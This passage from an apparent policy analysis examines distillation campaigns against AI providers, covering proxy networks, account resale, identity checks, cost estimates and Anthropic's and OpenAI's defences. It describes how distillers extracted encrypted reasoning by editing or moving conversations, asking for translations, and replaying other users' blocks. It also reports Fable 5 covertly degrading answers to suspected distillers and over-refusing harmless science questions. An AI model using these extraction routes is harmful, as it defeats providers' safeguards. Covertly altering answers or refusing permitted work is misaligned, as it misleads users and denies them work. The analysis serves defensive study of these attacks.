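Accounts that all connect from one data centre are easy to link, so operators rent residential proxies. These are networks of consumer devices running small pieces of relay code (Decipher, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*, 2026). IPIDEA, one of the largest, advertised more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026).

In January 2026 Google and its partners took legal action against dozens of domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and route traffic. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google had seen more than 550 hacking and espionage groups use IPIDEA's proxy network in a single week. Dubois, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes in *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* that the action was expected to remove over nine million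 devices from it.

Dubois lists ten proxy brands that IPIDEA controlled or was connected to. An operator who spread accounts across several of these brands to keep them apart may have been renting from related suppliers, which would have given providers another way to link the accounts. These connections also meant that one legal action could damage many services that looked separate. The reports do not establish whether proxy prices rose afterwards or how quickly customers found other networks, so the disruption shows that the supply is vulnerable but not that it stayed smaller.

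Some web shops sell accounts alongside other services for fraud, so operators do not have to find a separate supplier for each. Okta, which sells login security, found dozens of such shops built from the same Vietnamese company's templates. Their other services included residential proxies, racks of phones for managing many accounts, and browsers designed to evade device fingerprinting.

### Identity verification

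In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Somebody verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check.

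Buying a passport and selfie to pass an identity check costs more than buying a phone verification by text message. The closest available market price is for iris scans from Worldcoin, a project that uses them to establish that each user is a different person. Qian reports that dealers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30, more than a hundred times the average price of an American phone verification. An iris scan is not the same product as a passport and a selfie, so the price for Claude could be higher or lower.

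Qian reports that sellers have responded with forged documents and faked video, and that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. Her evidence for the recruitment again comes from informal conversations and desk research. No one has published the share of fraudulent applicants who pass. Lenhard was still finding discounts of more than 90% in June, two months after the checks began, so the checks had not made all access expensive. Whether they had any effect is unclear, because there are no comparable prices from before April.

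Qian warns that a seller can reuse the recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the recruits may be held responsible for them. Identity checks also don't stop the use of stolen keys, because the keys' owners would pass them.

Honest customers give up some privacy when they verify their identity. Anthropic says that Persona stores the verification images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and does not train models on them. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Persona also collects measurements of the user's face, which count as biometric data. Users cannot change their face after a leak as they could a password. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports wider concern about a few vendors holding identity data on millions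 of people.

Other customers may lose access. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences, temporary paper documents or student cards, so a person whose only valid ID is on their phone cannot pass. Users get several attempts and can ask for help if they fail. Anthropic has not said what proportion of its users it checks, but the earlier example of a detector with 8% precision gives a rough idea of the trade-off. That detector flagged 90 abusers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If 5% of the innocent customers (an invented figure) could not or would not complete an identity check, about 50 of them would lose their accounts to make things harder for the 90 abusers.

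### A worked example of cost per request

The earlier cost formula adds the price of an account to its running cost and divides the sum by the number of requests it serves before a ban. The prices above make it possible to replace some of the invented numbers:

- **Account:** 26 cents for an American phone verification, with or without $30 for an identity. This assumes that both prices apply to an AI provider and that every attempt succeeds.
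- **Requests:** about 26 a day. Uren reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 1,150 per account, or 26 a day if every account lasted all 45 days, which is an assumption.
- **Running cost:** 10 cents a day for a proxy connection and other expenses. This is an invented figure and leaves out fees for the model itself.

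| Lifetime of an account | Requests served | Cost per request, phone check only | Cost per request, phone and identity checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 26 | 1.4 cents | $1.19 |
| 7 days | 179 | 0.5 cents | 17 cents |
| 45 days | 1,152 | 0.4 cents | 3 cents |

With a phone check alone, banning accounts after one day instead of 45 makes each request about three and a half times as expensive, but it still costs less than 2 cents. With an identity check as well, the same change makes each request about 39 times as expensive. Fast bans and expensive sign-ups therefore reinforce each other, because an adversary can easily replace a cheap account after a ban and can spread the cost of an expensive one over many requests if it lasts for weeks.

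For a campaign of 28.8 million requests, the total cost ranges from about $120,000, if the provider checks only phone numbers and accounts last 45 days, to about $34 million, if it checks identities and accounts last one day. The second figure is unrealistic because the operator would need more than a million different people to pass the identity check in 45 days. Recruiters would run short of people long before that, and the price of an identity would presumably rise well above $30.

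The adversary can compensate by sending more requests through each account. At Alibaba's reported July peak of about 860 requests per account per day, a $30 identity would cost about 3.5 cents per request even if the account lasted a single day. However, that volume would make the accounts easier to notice.

The last column of the table also applies only if every account must pass the identity check. Anthropic checks only some users, and an operator whose account is selected can abandon it and open another for 26 cents. A selective check therefore costs the operator no more than a ban would, unless the provider quickly recognises the new account too. Checking everyone would remove this option, but it would also extend the privacy and access problems to all honest customers.

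### Whether higher prices are enough

Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber security policy, expects the market to adjust to any government restriction short of an outright ban, because "there is too much money to be made". Drawing on Qian's research, he argues that the supply chain would exist even if no laboratory were distilling models, because professors, programmers and hobbyists pay for it. He thinks action against particular companies is more promising, since Alibaba has American investors and a New York listing, but doubts that the US government would accept the damage to its relations with China.

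Even if a market survives, it may become too expensive for many of its customers. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, thinks that expensive SIM cards probably reduce malicious activity in the countries that have them. The researchers measured prices rather than the amount of abuse, but his inference is reasonable because spammers who earn a fraction of a cent per message cannot pay much for an account.

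How much a price rise deters misuse depends on what the account is for. A $30 identity would end the farming of $5 free credits, because the operator would lose $25 on every account. It would add only 15% to the first month's cost of a $200 subscription that a station divides among its customers, and nothing in later months if the account survived. Laboratories can presumably afford more than credit farmers or stations, because they are buying training data that may improve a commercial model.

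Chinese developers are also less sensitive to price than the discounts suggest, because they cannot legitimately buy Claude at the official price. Academics and engineers in China told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, 2026). If stations had to charge the full American price, some of these customers would probably still pay it, and others would switch to a domestic model. Uren is therefore probably right that the market will last, but his argument does not show that it would stay the same size. Providers could considerably reduce the cheapest forms of abuse by making accounts more expensive, but they would still have to find the better-funded operators in their own records.

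## What happened when providers changed their defences

The misuse a provider counts can rise after it improves its defences. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Between May and July it observed more than nine times as many exchanges from Alibaba alone as from all three campaigns it had disclosed in February. The new checks are very unlikely to have caused the increase. Distillers had probably become more active, and Anthropic may also have become better at recognising them. Before-and-after comparisons are the closest thing to a test against real adversaries, but they include only the misuse that the provider recognises.

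### How Anthropic restricted the use of Claude's reasoning

The most detailed comparison concerns Claude's reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted form. Distillers had recovered it by moving the encrypted text to a new conversation, or by editing the old conversation, and then getting Claude to write the reasoning out. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check meant to prevent this:

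1. Claude answers a message and returns its reasoning as an encrypted block.
2. The customer's program sends the block back with the next message and the rest of the conversation.
3. The server checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the block are the ones that produced it.
4. If anything has changed, the server returns an error. The customer can instead choose to have the server discard the block and answer without it.

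Anthropic began enforcing the check on 31 August 2026, at first only for new API accounts, where it saw the highest concentration of abuse. On the later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account.

On several models, the server also ignores reasoning that comes from an unlinked account. It may do the same for reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*. A distiller who loses an account may therefore also lose the use of any encrypted reasoning stored from it.

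Anthropic can apply these rules without knowing why a customer sent a request. The server treats adversaries and honest customers alike, so an adversary gains nothing by imitating an honest customer. Opening more accounts defeats a rate limit, but it does not help against these rules.

### Classifiers, bans and charges

Anthropic also has to stop people from simply asking Claude for its reasoning. KultureGeek, a French technology site, describes two classifiers designed to detect direct and indirect requests for it, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Teams inside and outside the company tried to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. This is better than testing by the designers alone, although the outside teams presumably had less time and money than a rival laboratory.

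Anthropic also changed the penalties for blocked requests. Under the June version of its *Refusals and fallback*, developers did not pay for a request that Claude refused before producing any output, and the request did not count against their rate limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for such refusals in some categories. The current version lists three: dangerous biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning. All refused requests now count against rate limits.

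The charge for refused requests is aimed at adversaries who try many prompts to find one that works. According to Anthropic's September report, one laboratory tried 12,000 extraction techniques, and Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If each request had 2,000 tokens at $5 per million tokens (both invented figures), the experiment would cost $120 even if every request were refused and billed. A thief with a stolen key wouldn't pay the charge. The rate limit would be little obstacle either, since the lowest standard limit of 1,000 requests a minute allows 12,000 in 12 minutes. The greater risk for the laboratory is probably that a burst of refusals leads Anthropic to its accounts.

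Faster bans may matter more. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. In the earlier worked example, an account that passed only a phone check and sent 26 requests a day cost 1.4 cents per request if it lasted one day. If it lasted two hours, the operator would still pay 26 cents for the account, plus about 1 cent to run it, but would average only 2.2 requests, raising the cost to about 12 cents per request. An operator sending requests at the rate of Alibaba's July peak could send about 70 in two hours, keeping the cost below half a cent per request. However, the reports do not include the typical time before a ban, and the fastest cases may have been the most conspicuous campaigns.

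### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the underlying measure as the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which Anthropic put at "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

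This is narrower than a 90% fall in distillation, because distillers can still use accounts that remain active to collect Claude's final answers, which are also useful for training. The figure does not show how many distillers stopped or how much worse their models became.

A 90% cut also lets through ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Alibaba's campaign produced over 151 million exchanges in about three months. A 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three of the campaigns that Anthropic considered serious enough to disclose in February, while a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. These figures only illustrate the scale, because exchanges are not reasoning tokens. Anthropic found in its own research that distillers could benefit significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so even 1.5 million might be useful to them.

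Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose that before the change, distillers extracted 100 million reasoning tokens a day and Anthropic recognised 90 million. Afterwards, they switched to less familiar methods and extracted 30 million, of which Anthropic recognised 3 million. The measured reduction would be 97%, but the real one would be 70%. These numbers are invented, and the actual error could be much smaller. Anthropic could test for it by having an outside team secretly extract reasoning, then checking how much of it Anthropic had counted.

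The reports of the October post do not separate the effects of the new rules, the classifiers and the bans. Some of the fall might have come from Anthropic's earlier work, or from laboratories finishing their campaigns. Anthropic could partly isolate the effect of the reasoning check by comparing accounts opened in the last week of August with those opened in the first week of September. According to its notes on Fable 5.1, the server also records mismatches from accounts opened before 31 August, but acts on them only if the customer has chosen how to handle them. The two groups should otherwise be similar, unless distillers bought older accounts to avoid the check. Anthropic has apparently not published such a comparison.

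Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its classifiers and called their protection "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons. The news reports omit the true-positive rate and whether the 0.1% refers to all requests or to a test set. Even at 0.1%, most flags can be wrong if abuse is rare enough, as in the first section's example. The actual rate may be lower, but the published figure is not enough to establish that most blocked requests came from distillers.

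The results also cover a short period. The French site KultureGeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. Clubic, another French site, adds that the company does not know how long the defences will work. The image-classifier detectors described earlier looked strong until Feng and colleagues designed attacks against them, so a few weeks of good results are weak evidence that the new defences will still work a year later.

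### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI responded to the July campaign with a similar mix of measures. The Tribune reports that it banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, strengthened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its monitoring for related networks. It also blocked a way for someone who had another user's encrypted reasoning to replay it and recover the contents.

Tom's Hardware describes another added check, which holds back output that might expose the model's reasoning. Providers usually stream an answer to the caller as the model writes it, so without a hold, a classifier could recognise the reasoning only after some of it had reached the caller.

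OpenAI did not publish a percentage comparable to Anthropic's, but the independent researchers who tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July provide some evidence. They gave encrypted reasoning from each company's advanced models to its weaker models, which wrote it out in plain text. After the providers acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

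In this before-and-after test, the people checking the defence did not work for the provider. The test shows that the known attack stopped working, but not that a modified one would fail. The researchers' paper is dated 10 August, three weeks before Anthropic began enforcing its check on edited conversations. Earlier fixes may therefore account for part of the reduction Anthropic announced in October.

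When OpenAI published its post, it still had to extend the same protections to copies of its models hosted by partners, and attacks that use tool output needed further checks. No one has published a measurement of the stronger sign-up controls' effect, so it is unclear whether checks at sign-up would have worked without the other changes.

### Weekly limits on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic had tried a simpler measure a year earlier. On 28 August 2025 it added weekly usage limits to its Claude subscriptions, which had mainly relied on limits that reset every five hours. It said some subscribers ran Claude Code around the clock and others shared or resold their accounts. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

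A weekly limit separates heavy users from ordinary ones without examining any prompts. A week has about 34 five-hour periods. A developer might use up the five-hour allowance in ten of them, while a reseller with customers at all hours could use it up in all 34. If the weekly limit equalled 15 full allowances (an invented figure), the developer would not notice it, but the reseller would need more than twice as many subscriptions to serve the same customers.

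The 5% forecast was about inconvenience to subscribers, not abuse. Qian's and Lenhard's findings from 2026 show that resale continued. The resellers' discounts might have been even larger without the limits, but there are no comparable prices from before August 2025.

The October 2026 measures also include usage caps, but The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes them as restrictions on persistent abusers. A targeted cap can be much stricter than a general one because most honest customers never encounter it, but the provider must first decide who the abusers are.

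### Where the traffic went

A provider can reduce misuse of its own models by driving it elsewhere. The table compares the moves Anthropic reported with what it could see in its own records afterwards.

| Move | Example | What Anthropic could still record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To other accounts | Alibaba's switch to a second pool after a ban | The requests, under new account names |
| To a newer Claude model | MiniMax's redirection of nearly half its traffic within 24 hours | The requests |
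| To an older Claude model | Zhipu's switch from Fable to Opus 4.6 | The requests |
| To another provider | Zhipu's use of another US company's model | Little, except any grading of the answers with Claude |
| To a cloud partner | Proxy networks that spread traffic over third-party clouds | Depends on the partner's role and data retention |
| To purchased logs | SenseTime's purchases from data vendors | The original customers' requests, but not the sale |

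In the MiniMax case, unlike the others, the company was responding to a new product, not a new defence. But the case shows how quickly a large operation can change its target once it has working accounts and software. An operator avoiding a safeguard could presumably move just as fast.

Older models remain an obvious option for distillers. KultureGeek reports that in October the new classifiers covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, a list that omits Opus 4.6. Anthropic planned to add them to any future model capable enough to attract distillers. Its documentation also indicates that every Claude model can read reasoning blocks from Opus 4.8 and earlier Opus models. Distillers who switch to these older models have to train on a weaker model's outputs, so the defence still has some effect, and the gap in coverage will close as Anthropic retires them.

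Anthropic first enforced the reasoning check only on new accounts, which left another gap. Older accounts could still edit conversations on Opus 5.5, which would make them more valuable to a distiller than accounts opened in September. Anthropic closed this gap on Fable 5.2 by applying the check to all accounts, but older accounts are still exempt on Opus 5.5 and the other models where the check began.

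Defences are harder to apply uniformly across cloud platforms, and an adversary needs only one route with weak enforcement. Anthropic says its reasoning check covers accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models at several hosts, told developers that enforcement through its service depended on the provider.

Anthropic cannot use its own records to detect when a proxy reseller sells logs, but it can reduce what the buyer gets by tying encrypted reasoning to accounts. On models with this restriction, a buyer using an unlinked account cannot get Claude to read any encrypted reasoning in the logs. The buyer can still train on the visible answers and on any reasoning traces the reseller extracted before the sale.

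KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured extraction only on its own platform. If a laboratory moved half of its Claude requests to another company, Anthropic would record a success even though total distillation stayed the same. The other company might record an increase and conclude that its own defences had weakened.

### Why providers share indicators

Displacement gives competing providers a reason to cooperate. OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign through government channels and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023. According to RoboRhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft*, the companies' joint defences became public through a Bloomberg report of 6 April 2026.

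When an operator uses several providers, a warning from one can give the others some of the evidence they lack. It can also save them time, because when Anthropic bans a group of accounts, the same network may be about to send the same prompts to another provider. In its dating-app investigation, Anthropic found that the operators used other laboratories' models for work that did not involve conversation, so it passed its findings to those laboratories. None of the companies could have seen the whole operation in its own records.

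Descriptions of techniques are probably more useful than lists of accounts, which operators can replace within hours. The researchers' attack on encrypted reasoning worked against three companies, so a clear description from any one of them would have helped the other two. Payment details and network addresses are somewhere in between, because they last longer than accounts but operators can still change them.

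Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly identifies a small company as a distiller and three others act on the warning, the company could lose access to four models and have to appeal four times. Providers can limit this by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, as they would a flag from an imprecise detector. It is unclear how many of the 2026 bans followed from another company's warning, and no one has published a measurement of the benefit of sharing.

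### What the changes cost

Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. The actual loss may be smaller, because some of the accounts used stolen cards and the cardholders would have reclaimed the money. Still, a provider loses some revenue by blocking distillers, which makes its efforts more credible than if the bans cost it nothing.

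The reasoning check created work for honest developers. Many programs edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example to replace old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long. Others insert a reminder and remove it after one turn, or change the available tools partway through a task. On affected accounts, these programs receive errors until their developers change the code. In the meantime, developers can let the server discard the reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens they pay for.

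Anthropic changed its own products, so Claude Code users do not have to do anything, but the makers of competing coding tools had to adapt theirs. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits and has a plausible security reason for the check. Still, developers who had already lost access to Claude subscriptions may have seen the check as another reason to distrust the company.

Most honest customers probably pay very little for refused requests. If 0.1% of a customer's 100,000 requests were wrongly refused and billed, the 100 charges would come to about $1 at the prices assumed above. But false positives may fall unevenly across customers. Anthropic explains that refusals for reasoning extraction usually come from prompts that ask the model to show its thinking, for instance in a field called "reasoning" that it fills in before answering. A company that uses such a field in a template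 could have most of its requests refused, while thousands of other customers have none refused. Anthropic recommends no alternative model for this category and tells developers to change the prompt.

Fable 5 had a worse problem in June. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that its original safeguards could degrade or alter answers to suspected distillers without the user's knowledge. After complaints, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised providers to alter suspected distillers' answers covertly, although Anthropic had already found that honest researchers would not accept being unsure whether their own results were reliable.

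Detection also needs stored data. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days* describes a retention rule that changed what "zero data retention" meant for some buyers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, lists the rule among users' complaints about Fable 5, along with frequent refusals of harmless science questions. Whatever the rule's main purpose, the July campaign against OpenAI shows why it would be useful to investigators. The operators worked at low volume for 23 days before the spike that OpenAI reported. An investigator who began at the spike with only a week of stored prompts could not have read the first requests, whereas 30 days of prompts would have covered the whole campaign. Stored prompts also include the confidential text of every honest customer, so a law firm that had promised its clients that nobody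 would keep their documents might have to choose another model.
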